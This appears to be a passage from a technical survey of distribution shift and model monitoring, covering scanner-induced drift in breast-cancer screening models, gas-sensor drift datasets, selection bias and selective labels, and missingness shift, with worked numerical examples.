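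A classifier, however, reduces each image to a single score, and the scores from two scanners usually do overlap. If the frequency of cancer among images scoring 0.7 differs between the old scanner and the new one, the covariate shift assumption is false for scores, whether or not it holds for images. Labelled cases from both scanners can show whether the frequencies differ.

### A breast-screening model on unfamiliar scanners

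In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) tested a breast-cancer model on images from four makes of scanner. They used 3,221 screening cases from scanner A to set the model's decision threshold so that its sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) equalled its specificity (the share of cancer-free images it clears). They then ran the model on roughly 4,000 cases from each of three scanners that were not in its training data. The cancer diagnoses came from biopsies, so poor image quality could not make the labels wrong.

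The model still ranked cancers above healthy images about as well as before, but at the old threshold the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially on all three new scanners. On scanner B, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295.

Their correction uses no labels from the new scanner. It replaces each new score with the reference score at the same rank, so the 90th percentile on the new scanner becomes the 90th percentile on the old one. For a single number, optimal transport makes the same pairing. The experiment in effect tests label preservation for scores.

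| Scanner | Country | Youden's index before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On C and D, the correction restored the balance mainly by trading one kind of error for the other, so the index barely changed. Roschewitz and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted probability of cancer and its actual frequency. It was 0.13 on the reference scanner, and on an unfamiliar scanner it was 0.29 before correction and 0.14 after. We would expect this pattern if the same score corresponded to a different probability of cancer on the unfamiliar scanner, so it is evidence against covariate shift for scores.

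The country column shows that scanner B was the only one in Hungary, so the most striking result could reflect the change in scanner, the change in population or both. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening the images from scanner A. This avoids the problem because the cases stayed the same and only the recording changed. The sharpening again upset the balance suddenly, and the correction soon restored it. A real update might alter images in other ways.

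In another simulation, scanner B gradually replaced scanner A, at 250 cases a week. During the changeover, the same breast could produce two different images depending on the scanner, so no single map described the pooled data. Fitting a separate correction for each scanner avoided this problem, and as few as 250 cases from a new scanner were enough for a good correction.

The method assumes that cancer is about as common as before. Between 1.8% and 2.5% of images were positive on each of the four scanners, so the assumption was roughly true. If cancer became much more common, more women would rightly get high scores, and the correction would push those scores back down. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against automatic correction when nobody knows what caused the shift.

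### Three years of gas-sensor readings

The gas-sensor collection covers real wear over a much longer period. Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta (2015) describe in *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* how their laboratory exposed the same 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases over 36 months, making 13,910 measurements. Each measurement consisted of 50 seconds of clean air, 100 seconds of gas and 200 more seconds of clean air. The usual task is to identify the gas. The experimenters knew which gas they had released, so the labels stayed correct however worn the sensors became.

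The collection is split into ten chronological batches. For each of the first nine, the UCI Machine Learning Repository reports the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested within that batch. Accuracy was about 99% or higher in all nine, and 100% in the ninth, which covers months 24 and 30. Readings from the worn sensors were evidently still distinct enough to identify the gases. If so, most of the damage was closer to gain drift than to noise, at least for this task, and regular recalibration could correct for it.

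*Anchor PCA* (2026) points out that the batches are strongly imbalanced and that their gas mixtures vary over time, which weakens the collection as a test of sensor drift alone. Toluene accounts for 74 of the 445 measurements in the first batch, none in the third, fourth and fifth, and exactly a sixth in the last. The monthly counts in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) are even more uneven, with three of the six gases missing from the first month and a single gas accounting for 525 of the 731 measurements in month 10. Between an early batch and a late one, both the recording and the label frequencies therefore change, and neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the combined change.

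The *e-spacings* test deals with much of this by adjusting each response for the gas and its concentration, then using at most three measurements of each gas from each later batch. Less controlled comparisons are hard to interpret. In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), a method for spotting unfamiliar substances scored 0.971 on acorn odours and 0.628 on the gas collection, where 0.5 is chance. The substances and the sensors both differed, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to drift.

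The order of measurements can also make results misleading. Dennler and colleagues examined a different dataset, in which 72 sensors in a wind tunnel recorded ten gases over 16 months. The times in the file names showed that the gases were recorded in blocks, often weeks apart, although the published description seemed to indicate a random order. A classifier could identify the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second of each recording, 20 seconds before any gas was released, because it was recognising the state of the sensors on that date.

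At least 17 publications had used these data to test gas classifiers. Dennler and colleagues then picked three gases recorded close together and subtracted each sensor's starting value. Accuracy after the gas arrived was only a little over 60%, against 33% for guessing. Their finding does not necessarily apply to the 36-month collection, whose documentation also describes a random order. But whole gases are missing from some of its months, so the dates may have contributed to the near-perfect accuracy within batches.

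Drift in the wind tunnel was strongest near the centre line, where the gas was most concentrated. Dennler and colleagues take this as a sign that exposure to the gas may have caused the drift. If so, a population change could cause a recording change, because sensors exposed to more gas would wear out faster.

### Fog, glare and dust

Fog and a worn detector can both make a camera's images pale and low in contrast, but replacing the camera helps only if the detector is worn. Let S be the signal that reaches the instrument. Bad viewing conditions change P(S|X), how the scene turns into a signal, while worn hardware changes P(X*|S), how the instrument records that signal. Either one changes P(X*|X). An engineer can check the hardware alone by presenting a known signal, such as a test card or gas from a cylinder.

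Published work doesn't always distinguish sensor drift from real changes in what the sensor measures. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) uses the wind-tunnel data and describes the weaker readings farther from the source as drift, although the sensor modules were identical. A working sensor should give a weaker reading where there is less gas.

Unlike wear, fog may already be present in the reference data. If those data contain enough labelled foggy scenes, a foggier month can be ordinary covariate shift, and importance weighting may work well. The weighting fails if the reference data contain no fog as thick as that month's.

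The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone to sense the road. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is in FSD's monitor, which should detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

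NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear". Wipers can clear rain, headlights can compensate for darkness, and exposure settings can compensate for some glare. The definition concerns the scene more than worn parts, though NHTSA also asks about an update to camera cleaning.

These nine cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because NHTSA learned of them through crashes and the file has no count of drives on which the monitor worked. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the monitor's numbers of correct and false alarms, which would be more informative. According to Electrek (2026), an investigation of this type is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.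 NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 requests.

### When nobody could assign the label

Damage can be so severe that the recording no longer contains the information needed to predict the label. In the wind tunnel, readings four metres from the source came close to the sensors' background noise. In the numerical example, the best slope approaches zero as the sensor noise grows, so the best prediction for every case approaches the average label.

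Whether sensor degradation leaves the label unchanged depends on where the label comes from. If the label records whether a car is actually ahead, it stays the same even when fog turns the camera image completely white. But a completely white image has no label if the label is what an annotator sees in it. The mammography and gas-sensor studies avoid this problem because their labels came from biopsies and gas cylinders.

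A dead camera that sends only black frames is like the join that failed for every account. Engineers can still work out the model's average accuracy if the population has not changed, but a driver needs to know what is on the road now, and an average doesn't help with that.

When engineers ask annotators to label new images from a partly damaged sensor, the annotators can label the clearer images but may have to skip the unreadable ones. The labelled sample then contains fewer of the cases on which the model is most likely to fail, so the accuracy measured on it will usually be too high.

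## Selection bias

Annotators who skip unreadable images affect which cases enter the labelled data. So do volunteers, referral rules and loan officers, even when every instrument works. We can describe this selection with a *selection variable* S, which is 1 if a case enters the data and 0 if it does not.

Selection can affect the reference data, for example when a clinical study recruits mostly younger patients, or the deployment data, such as when a clinic begins to accept only urgent referrals. In this section, we assume the instruments work as before, so X means the inputs the model receives. Nothing else about a case is recorded.

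### What selection depends on

By Bayes' rule, the label distribution among selected cases with a given input is:

P(Y|X, S=1) = P(Y|X) × P(S=1|X, Y) / P(S=1|X)

The fraction is the chance of selection for cases with this input and label, divided by the chance of selection for all cases with this input. Selection leaves P(Y|X) unchanged only if the fraction is 1.

- **S depends only on recorded inputs.** The fraction is 1, so this is covariate shift. An example is a clinic that starts to accept only patients over 60, if age is one of the model's inputs.
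- **S depends only on the label.** P(X|Y) stays the same, so this is label shift. An example is a research dataset with every known cancer case and one in twenty of the healthy patients.
- **S depends on both, or on something unrecorded that is related to the label.** P(Y|X) generally changes, and neither standard assumption holds.

Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is 1 in 20% of cases with X = 0 and 80% of cases with X = 1. A model predicts that Y equals X, so it is wrong 20% of the time. The table shows what happens if certain cases are three times as likely as the rest to enter the deployment data.

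| Cases kept three times as often | Share with X = 1 | Positive when X = 0 | Positive when X = 1 | Positive overall | Model's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20% |
| X = 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 20% |
| Y = 1 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 20% |
| Y differs from X | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 43% |

Keeping more cases with X = 1 is exact covariate shift, and importance weighting correctly estimates a 20% error rate. But the share of positives rises from 0.50 to 0.65, so the shift cannot be label-preserving with ε below 0.15. Optimal transport moves a quarter of all cases from X = 0 to X = 1 and lets them keep their old labels, most of which are 0. It therefore estimates an error rate of 35%. (Strictly, no map T can do this, because it would have to split the cases with X = 0.)

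Selection on recorded inputs thus satisfies covariate shift but often breaks label preservation, while a sensor offset does the reverse. Selection can still preserve labels when it leaves their frequencies unchanged. For example, if a speech recogniser starts to receive only men's speech, each word may still occur as often as before, and a map from women's voices to men's could then keep the labels roughly right. Decker and colleagues, who developed the optimal transport monitor, include male-only speech among their test shifts.

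Keeping more positives triples the odds of a positive label at each input, which raises a probability of 0.20 to 0.43 and one of 0.80 to 0.92. The error rate stays at 20% because this model is equally accurate on positives and negatives, but its probabilities are wrong. If it still gives probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, it predicts that 59% of cases are positive when 75% are. Anyone who knows the new share of positives can correct the probabilities without retraining the model.

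The last row could arise if staff settle the straightforward cases themselves and pass the surprising ones to the model. The error rate more than doubles, but the share of cases with X = 1 and the share of positives both stay at one half, so monitoring those shares would not reveal the problem.

### How the route of selection decides the case

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) uses a simulated scan to show why the cause of selection matters. A model estimates a tumour's volume, Y, from an image, X. The image also depends on M, the dose of a contrast agent, which makes tissue show up more clearly. X = Y + M + noise, so a high image value can come from a large tumour or a large dose.

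If researchers pick images at random, there is no shift. If they discard poor-quality images, selection depends only on X, so the result is covariate shift. But if patients who received a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, P(Y|X) changes, even though the dose is unrelated to the tumour's size.

Suppose, for example, that volume and dose, measured from their averages, each follow N(0, 1) in the population, and that the noise is negligible. An image value of 2 then corresponds on average to a volume of 1 and a dose of 1. If selection raises the average dose to 1 without changing its spread, the same image value corresponds on average to a volume of 0.5 and a dose of 1.5. A model trained on the selected patients would therefore underestimate tumour volume in the population by 0.5 on average.

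In this example, selection has the same effect as a sensor offset. Tumour volumes at an image value of x + 1 among the selected patients have the same distribution as volumes at x in the population, so label preservation holds with ε = 0. Covariate shift fails because selecting patients by dose changes the distribution of tumour volumes at a given image value, even though the scanner is unchanged. If the model also received the dose as an input, selection would depend only on recorded inputs, and covariate shift would hold.

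Real datasets can have the same problem. Dockès and colleagues describe a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The people scanned had to be smokers and could not have had recent medical problems such as pneumonia. In a wider population, the winning model might mistake another disease for cancer. Testing it on a second, independently collected dataset is useful but might not reveal the problem. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will probably be scarce in both datasets.

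Writers use the term "sample selection bias" for opposite situations. Dockès and colleagues reserve it for selection that changes P(Y|X), as selection on dose does. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, uses it for selection that depends only on the inputs and so leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, treat it as another name for covariate shift and cite the economist James Heckman, although his own problem was closer to selection that changes P(Y|X).

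### Correcting for selection

Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 1979, considered how to estimate what women could earn when only those with jobs have wages on record. In simplified notation, a woman's wage is Y = bX + U, where U is everything unmeasured that affects her pay. She works, and her wage is visible, if cZ + V is above zero. Z contains measured factors such as whether she has children, and V is everything unmeasured that affects whether she works. Among women who work, the average wage is:

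bX + E(U | V > −cZ)

If U and V are independent, the last term is zero and an ordinary regression gives the right b. If they are related, the regression leaves out a term that varies with Z. Having children may then seem to affect wages when it only affects who works.

Heckman treated this term as a missing variable and estimated it. If U and V are jointly normal and V has variance 1, the term is a constant times φ(cZ)/Φ(cZ), where φ is the normal density and Φ(cZ) is the probability that the woman works. Analysts can estimate Φ(cZ) from data on all women, working or not, then compute the ratio and add it to the wage regression. Heckman applied such corrections to a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44 and found that selection bias mattered for estimates of labour supply, but he found little evidence of it in hourly wages. He shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for his work on selective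 samples.

The method can handle selection on unrecorded factors only because it assumes a particular distribution for them. It also needs information about the cases that selection left out. A lender that keeps rejected applications can estimate each applicant's chance of approval, but an engineer can't estimate a row's chance of being kept if the pipeline deletes rows without recording anything about them.

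Zadrozny notes that Heckman's procedure applies only to linear regression, and offers a correction that works for any classifier if S depends only on the inputs. If every input x has a known, positive chance of selection, we can weight each selected case by P(S=1)/P(S=1|x). The weighted average loss on selected cases then equals the average loss in the population. A case with a one-in-ten chance of selection in effect represents itself and nine similar cases that were not selected. By Bayes' rule, this weight equals the density ratio P(x)/P(x|S=1), so the method is importance weighting with the population as the deployment data.

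Zadrozny demonstrated this using records of charity donors whose average gift was 15.62. Each simulated selection kept donors from the four lower income bands with probability 0.3 and those from the four higher bands with probability 0.9. Over 1,000 selections, the unweighted average was consistently too high because richer donors tended to give more. The weighted estimates averaged 15.62, though they varied slightly more between selections.

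Selection on inputs does not always harm training. In another of Zadrozny's experiments, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. As the training set grew, logistic regression, which models P(Y|X) directly, came closer to the error rate it reached on unbiased samples. Naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, got worse. When Dockès and colleagues predicted who smoked in the UK Biobank health database, reweighting for age improved a linear model but made a more flexible one worse. The flexible model could already fit both young and old participants, so the weights only added variance.

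Average accuracy, however, depends on how common each input is, even when the model has learned P(Y|X) well. Zadrozny therefore argues that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training. Monitoring is a form of evaluation, so evidence that a flexible model trains well without weights doesn't justify leaving them out of its monitor.

Weighting also requires the reference data to cover the range of deployment inputs. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a dataset with only men, which no set of weights can make representative of a population that includes women. If the reference data include both sexes and the clinic starts to see only men, the women get a weight of zero. A monitor can therefore handle a narrower intake more easily than a wider one.

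Weighting can also fail when inputs are more spread out in deployment. In Kouw and Loog's example, reference inputs follow N(0, 1) and deployment inputs have the same mean. If the deployment variance is more than 2, the weights have infinite variance, and a single case may outweigh all the others. Liu and Ziebart note that guarantees for weighted training require the average squared weight to be finite, and that real data often don't meet this condition.

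In practice, the selection probabilities are estimates. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, analyse how errors in the weights affect the accuracy of the trained model. Errors in the estimated probabilities matter most for rarely selected cases. If a case's true chance of selection is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, its weight doubles, whereas the same 0.01 error at a true chance of 0.50 changes the weight by about 2%.

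### Labels only for chosen cases

Sometimes selection hides only the labels. A judge who detains a defendant before trial knows the defendant's record, but nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain *selective labels*, a term Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017 for outcomes that are visible only after certain decisions.

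D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans and had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. The company could easily check the model's decisions where the model was stricter than the officers, because repayment showed which of them was right, but not where it was more lenient, because those applicants never received a loan.

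If the decision depends only on recorded inputs, weighting can correct for the missing labels. But the model may also be moving to a population with different inputs. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, treat both problems together. They estimate a model's average loss at a new hospital, using unlabelled patients from that hospital and data from an old one where doctors tested only some patients. They make four assumptions:

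1. Among patients at the old hospital with the same inputs, having a label is unrelated to what the label is.
2. P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals.
3. Every kind of patient at the old hospital has at least some minimum chance of getting a label.
4. No kind of patient is more common at the new hospital than at the old one by more than a fixed factor.

Let D be 1 if a patient has a label and 0 otherwise. The loss at the new hospital is then the following average over patients at the old one:

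average of [P_new(X) / P_old(X)] × [D / P_old(D=1|X)] × loss

The first bracket corrects for the change in population and the second for the missing labels. If a certain kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital, and doctors at the old one tested a quarter of such patients, each labelled case of that kind has a weight of 2 × 4 = 8.

Multiplying the weights can make the estimate unstable, so Ulichney and Coston use double machine learning to combine them with a regression. They train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the inputs, then average its predictions over patients at the new hospital. They use the weighted cases from the old hospital to correct errors in those predictions. The remaining bias comes mainly from products of the errors in the weights and in the regression, so it is small if both errors are small.

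Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. One hospital supplied the reference data, and three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity served as deployment hospitals. They used real patient data but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true loss. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a label.

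The combined method had the least bias across the three hospitals. A method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the loss, and the overestimate grew as labelling depended more strongly on patients' characteristics. A method that corrected only for missing labels was roughly accurate when the population stayed the same but was biased at the other hospitals. The combined method's advantage was less clear in typical error, which includes variance as well as bias. A simpler method did about as well at two of the three hospitals, and at the third the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

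Ulichney and Coston also broke each assumption in turn. The combined method performed fairly well under weak overlap. But every method became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both the outcome and who had a label, or when P(Y|X) differed between the populations. Neither problem is directly testable from the observed data.

Unrecorded factors are a serious concern in their final experiment, which uses real laboratory results as labels. One label is whether a patient has elevated troponin, a sign of heart damage. The model's inputs are demographics, admission details and the type of intensive-care unit. A doctor who orders a troponin test may have seen chest pain or an abnormal heart trace, which those inputs do not include. The methods sometimes gave very different estimates, and there is no way to tell which was closest because the results of tests that doctors never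 ordered are unknown.

Weighting cannot remove this kind of bias. Suppose that 20% of applicants with a certain income would default. Loan officers interview them and approve the more convincing half. Of those approved, 10% default, while 30% of those refused would have defaulted. Because half are approved, each approved applicant gets a weight of 2, which leaves the estimated default rate at 10%. Without assumptions about the refused half, the lender can conclude only that the true rate is between 5% and 55%.

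*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction. If the decision-maker sees information that the model does not, the data give only a range for some performance measures. Exact values require sufficient overlap and selection that depends only on recorded inputs.

D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated such a range for the difference between a model's error rate and that of human decision-makers. If both kinds of error count equally, the range is twice as wide as the share of applicants whom humans refused but the model would approve. If that share is 10%, the range is 20 percentage points wide, because the model could be right about all of these applicants or wrong about all of them. Data from a randomised trial of two human decision processes, such as loan officers with and without AI advice, can narrow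 the range.

The problem gets worse when the deployed model makes the decisions itself. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a range of models accepts only people with X = 1, all of whom have Y = 1, so the labels contain no information about anyone else, however long the model runs. Retraining only on accepted cases can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the one that retraining would converge to if every label were visible.

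When nobody can observe the missing outcomes, expert judgement may be the only evidence available. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent doctors from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It applies the usual accuracy measures to patients with known outcomes, and compares the model's predictions for the other patients with clinicians' guesses about what would have happened. It evaluates the two groups separately because those guesses may be wrong.

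## Missing data

A model's input can be missing because nobody measured it or because a pipeline lost the value. For each input, the *missingness indicator* M is 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. If the cases stay the same, a change in which values are missing is a recording change. Whether it is also covariate shift depends on why the values are missing and whether the model and its monitor receive M.

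### Three mechanisms and the usual repairs

The standard classification of missing data goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin's work in 1976.

- Values are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap is unrelated to anything in the data, as when a technician drops a tray of blood samples.
- They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on recorded values. For example, doctors may order cholesterol tests more often for older patients, and every patient's age is on file.
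- They are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on something unrecorded. Heavy drinkers may be more likely than other patients to leave a question about alcohol blank.

The term "missing at random" is misleading, since such gaps can be highly systematic. The recorded data cannot rule out that values are "missing not at random", because the evidence would lie in the values nobody recorded.

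Most models need a number in every field, so engineers impute, or fill in, the missing values. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual methods. Mean imputation fills every gap with the average of the recorded values. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other values, and multiple imputation draws several plausible values and combines the results. Engineers can also preserve the information that a value is missing, either by adding M to the model's inputs or by training a separate model for each combination of available inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 such combinations, and many will have few training cases.

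### A value silently stored as zero

Suppose again that X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that Y is 1 in 20% of cases with X = 0 and 80% of cases with X = 1. A pipeline now loses half of the X values at random and records them as 0.

| What the model receives | Share of rows | Positive labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No indicator: 0 | 75% | 40% |
| No indicator: 1 | 25% | 80% |
| With indicator: genuine 0 | 25% | 20% |
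| With indicator: genuine 1 | 25% | 80% |
| With indicator: missing | 50% | 50% |

Without the missingness indicator, the share of positives among zeros rises from 20% to 40%, so the covariate shift assumption fails. The indicator separates missing rows from genuine zeros, whose share of positives stays at 20%.

A model that predicts Y = X was wrong 20% of the time before the fault and is now wrong 35% of the time. Importance weighting without the indicator still estimates 20%. Optimal transport correctly estimates 35% because it moves a quarter of all cases from 1 to 0 along with their labels, as the fault did. This works even though the fault breaks label preservation by merging true ones with true zeros. But the recorded inputs would look the same if X = 1 had become rarer, and then 20% would be correct.

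The indicator helps less when gaps are not random. Suppose the reference data have random gaps, and half of the rows with missing values are positive. If the instrument then loses only ones, 80% of the rows with missing values are positive, while complete rows keep their old positive rates of 20% for zeros and 80% for ones. If gaps depend on the label, the rates in complete rows change too. For example, if half of the positive cases and none of the negative cases lose their value, every row with a missing value is positive, and the positive rates in complete rows fall to 11% for zeros and 67% for ones.

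The table below applies when the cases are unchanged, the pattern of missing values has changed, and the missing values matter for the label.

| Kind of gap | Does covariate shift hold? | What a monitor can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator kept, gaps random or dependent only on recorded values | Yes, for the values and indicator together | Importance weighting, if the reference data contain similar gaps |
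| Indicator kept, gaps dependent on the missing value | For complete rows | Importance weighting on complete rows, new labels for the rest |
| Indicator kept, gaps dependent on the outcome | Not if that dependence has changed | New labels |
| Indicator lost | No | Random masking of the reference data, if the losses are random |
| Gap filled with a constant | Not if genuine cases can have that value | The same as for a lost indicator |

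### Vaccinations missing from the record

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) begins with a real case of a lost indicator. A regional healthcare provider in the United States had records of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19, and only 40.5% were marked as vaccinated. Public-health data showed that between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and nobody had told the provider. A blank in the record could therefore mean "not vaccinated" or "no information".

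If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded vaccination rate would rise immediately. Suppose 80% of patients are vaccinated but only 40% are recorded as vaccinated. Two-thirds of the patients with a blank are then vaccinated. If the new form records every vaccinated patient, none of the patients with a blank are vaccinated. A model that learned what a blank meant under the old form would be wrong under the new one, even though no patient's health had changed.

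Zhou and colleagues define *missingness shift* as a change in the mechanism that determines which values go missing, while P(X, Y) stays the same between the reference and deployment data. In their set-up, missing values appear as zeros.

Their Proposition 1 covers the case in which the missingness indicator M is available. If gaps occur independently of the other variables, or depend only on inputs that are never missing, then P(Y|X*, M) is the same in both datasets. Missingness shift is then covariate shift, provided that M is treated as part of the input.

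The proof uses Bayes' rule. The joint probability of a label, the recorded values and the pattern of gaps is a sum over the possible hidden values. Each term is the probability of the label and the full set of inputs, times the probability of that pattern given them. Under the stated conditions, the pattern's probability is the same in every term and for every label, so it factors out of both this sum and the total over all labels, and cancels when we divide the first by the second. The result depends only on P(X, Y), which has not changed. If the chance of a gap depended on the hidden value or the label, it would differ between terms and would not generally cancel.

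*Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to cases where whether a value is missing depends on any values recorded in the same row, even if those inputs are missing in other rows. If this holds in both the reference and the deployment data, the best possible predictor stays the same. The paper also tests how well trained models approximate that predictor, using 100,000 simulated cases with 50 inputs. The models were trained on data with half of the values missing and tested on data with a quarter missing.

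A model can lose accuracy even when P(Y|X*, M) is stable. When missingness was random or depended only on recorded values, the best predictor stayed accurate, as expected from theory. The trained models lost more accuracy, by amounts that varied with the method. Finite training data may include too few rows with a particular pattern of missing values for a model to predict well on them.

A monitor that uses importance weighting needs labelled rows with missing values, and it has none if the reference data are complete and gaps appear only after deployment. Engineers can create such rows by deleting values from the reference data. Random deletion is enough if the real gaps are random, but if older patients have more gaps, for example, engineers have to delete more values from older patients' rows.

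### What happens when the indicator is lost

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, two inputs carry the same information. The first is nearly always missing in the reference data and the second nearly always present, and in deployment this is reversed. An unadjusted linear model learns to rely on the second input, which in deployment is almost always recorded as zero, so the model does no better than predicting the average label every time.

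In the second example, the model does worse than guessing the mean. With numbers chosen for illustration, let X₁ follow N(0, 1), let X₂ = −3X₁ + v, and let Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + e, where v and e are independent noise with variance 1. The terms in X₁ cancel, so Y = v + e, which has variance 2. With both inputs, the model's only error is e, and its mean squared error is 1. If X₁ then goes missing and arrives as zero, the model predicts X₂ alone. Its error becomes 3X₁ + e, which gives a mean squared error of 10, compared with 2 for guessing the mean. Larger coefficients can make the ratio of these two errors as large as we like. Adding a missingness indicator alone would not help this model, because its training data contained no rows without X₁.

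To correct for the change, we would like to know how many values are missing, but we cannot tell from the recorded data. If half of all values are truly non-zero and the pipeline records half of those as zero, a quarter of the recorded values are non-zero. We would see the same fraction if a quarter of the values were truly non-zero and none were missing.

The relative rate is easier to find. A recorded zero may be a gap, but a non-zero value must be genuine. Let q be the true share of non-zero values, and let mₛ and mₜ be the shares of values missing in the reference and deployment data. The recorded shares of non-zero values are (1 − mₛ)q and (1 − mₜ)q, and q cancels when we divide:

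(1 − mₜ)q / (1 − mₛ)q = (1 − mₜ) / (1 − mₛ) = 1 − r

Zhou and colleagues call r the relative missingness rate. If the share of patients marked as vaccinated rises from 40% to 80%, the ratio is 2 and r is −1. The record has become twice as complete, though it may have gone from 50% to 100% complete or from 45% to 90%.

This assumes that q has not changed. The ratio would also rise if more patients had been vaccinated in the meantime, so the calculation measures a change in recording only if we already know that the recording changed and q did not.

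If r is between 0 and 1, we can make the correction by setting a random share r of each input's recorded values to zero in the reference data and keeping the labels. If the losses are random and independent across inputs, the result has the same distribution as labelled deployment data. Zhou and colleagues train a new model on this data, but we can also use it to score the old one. In the example with silently stored zeros, r is 0.5, and masking half of the reference values gives the correct error rate of 35%.

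If r is negative, as it would be after the new intake form, the reference data already have too many gaps, and masking cannot restore lost values. Their algorithm then sets r to zero for that input, so the adjusted data still differ from the deployment data. Random masking therefore can't correct the case that motivated the work.

### The linear correction

Linear models have a correction that works whether r is positive or negative. The coefficients that minimise squared error are:

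β = E[X*ᵀX*]⁻¹ E[X*ᵀY]

The first factor depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled deployment data are enough to estimate it. The second, the cross-moment between inputs and label, has to come from the reference data. Random gaps in a share m of an input's values multiply its cross-moment by 1 − m, because those products become zero. To get from the reference cross-moment to the deployment one, we therefore divide by 1 − mₛ and multiply by 1 − mₜ, which is the same as multiplying by 1 − r:

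βₜ = Eₜ[X*ᵀX*]⁻¹ ((1 − r) ⊙ Eₛ[X*ᵀY])

The symbol ⊙ means that each input's cross-moment has its own factor.

The published formula, Proposition 2, has r where 1 − r should be, and so does the algorithm based on it. The appendix correctly derives the ratio (1 − mₜ)/(1 − mₛ), which the paper defines as 1 − r, but replaces it with r in the last line. If missingness has not changed, r is 0, and the printed formula wrongly makes every coefficient zero. With 1 − r, and a constant input for the intercept, the formula gives predictions of 0.4 and 0.8 in the example with silently stored zeros, which match the table.

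Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on two simulated datasets, one in which the two inputs were copies of each other and one in which they affected the label in opposite directions. One input had more missing values in deployment than in the reference data, and the other had fewer. The figures are squared errors divided by the variance of the label, so always predicting the label's mean gives an error of 1.

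| Linear model | Copied inputs | Opposing inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on deployment labels | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| No adjustment | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Linear correction | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Random masking | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Imputation of all zeros | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The linear correction did almost as well as training on deployment labels, which suggests that the code used the correct formula. Random masking did worse because it could adjust only one of the two inputs. (The noise described in the paper would give even a perfect model a score of at least 0.8 on the copied inputs, so the simulation apparently used much less.)

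More flexible models sometimes needed no correction. On the copied inputs, unadjusted boosted decision trees scored 0.17, the same as trees trained on deployment labels, probably because they had learned to use whichever copy was present. On the opposing inputs, the unadjusted trees scored 0.48, compared with 0.20 for trees trained on deployment labels. In tests that combined real inputs from three public datasets with simulated labels and gaps, the linear correction reduced the unadjusted linear model's error by 3% to 10%.

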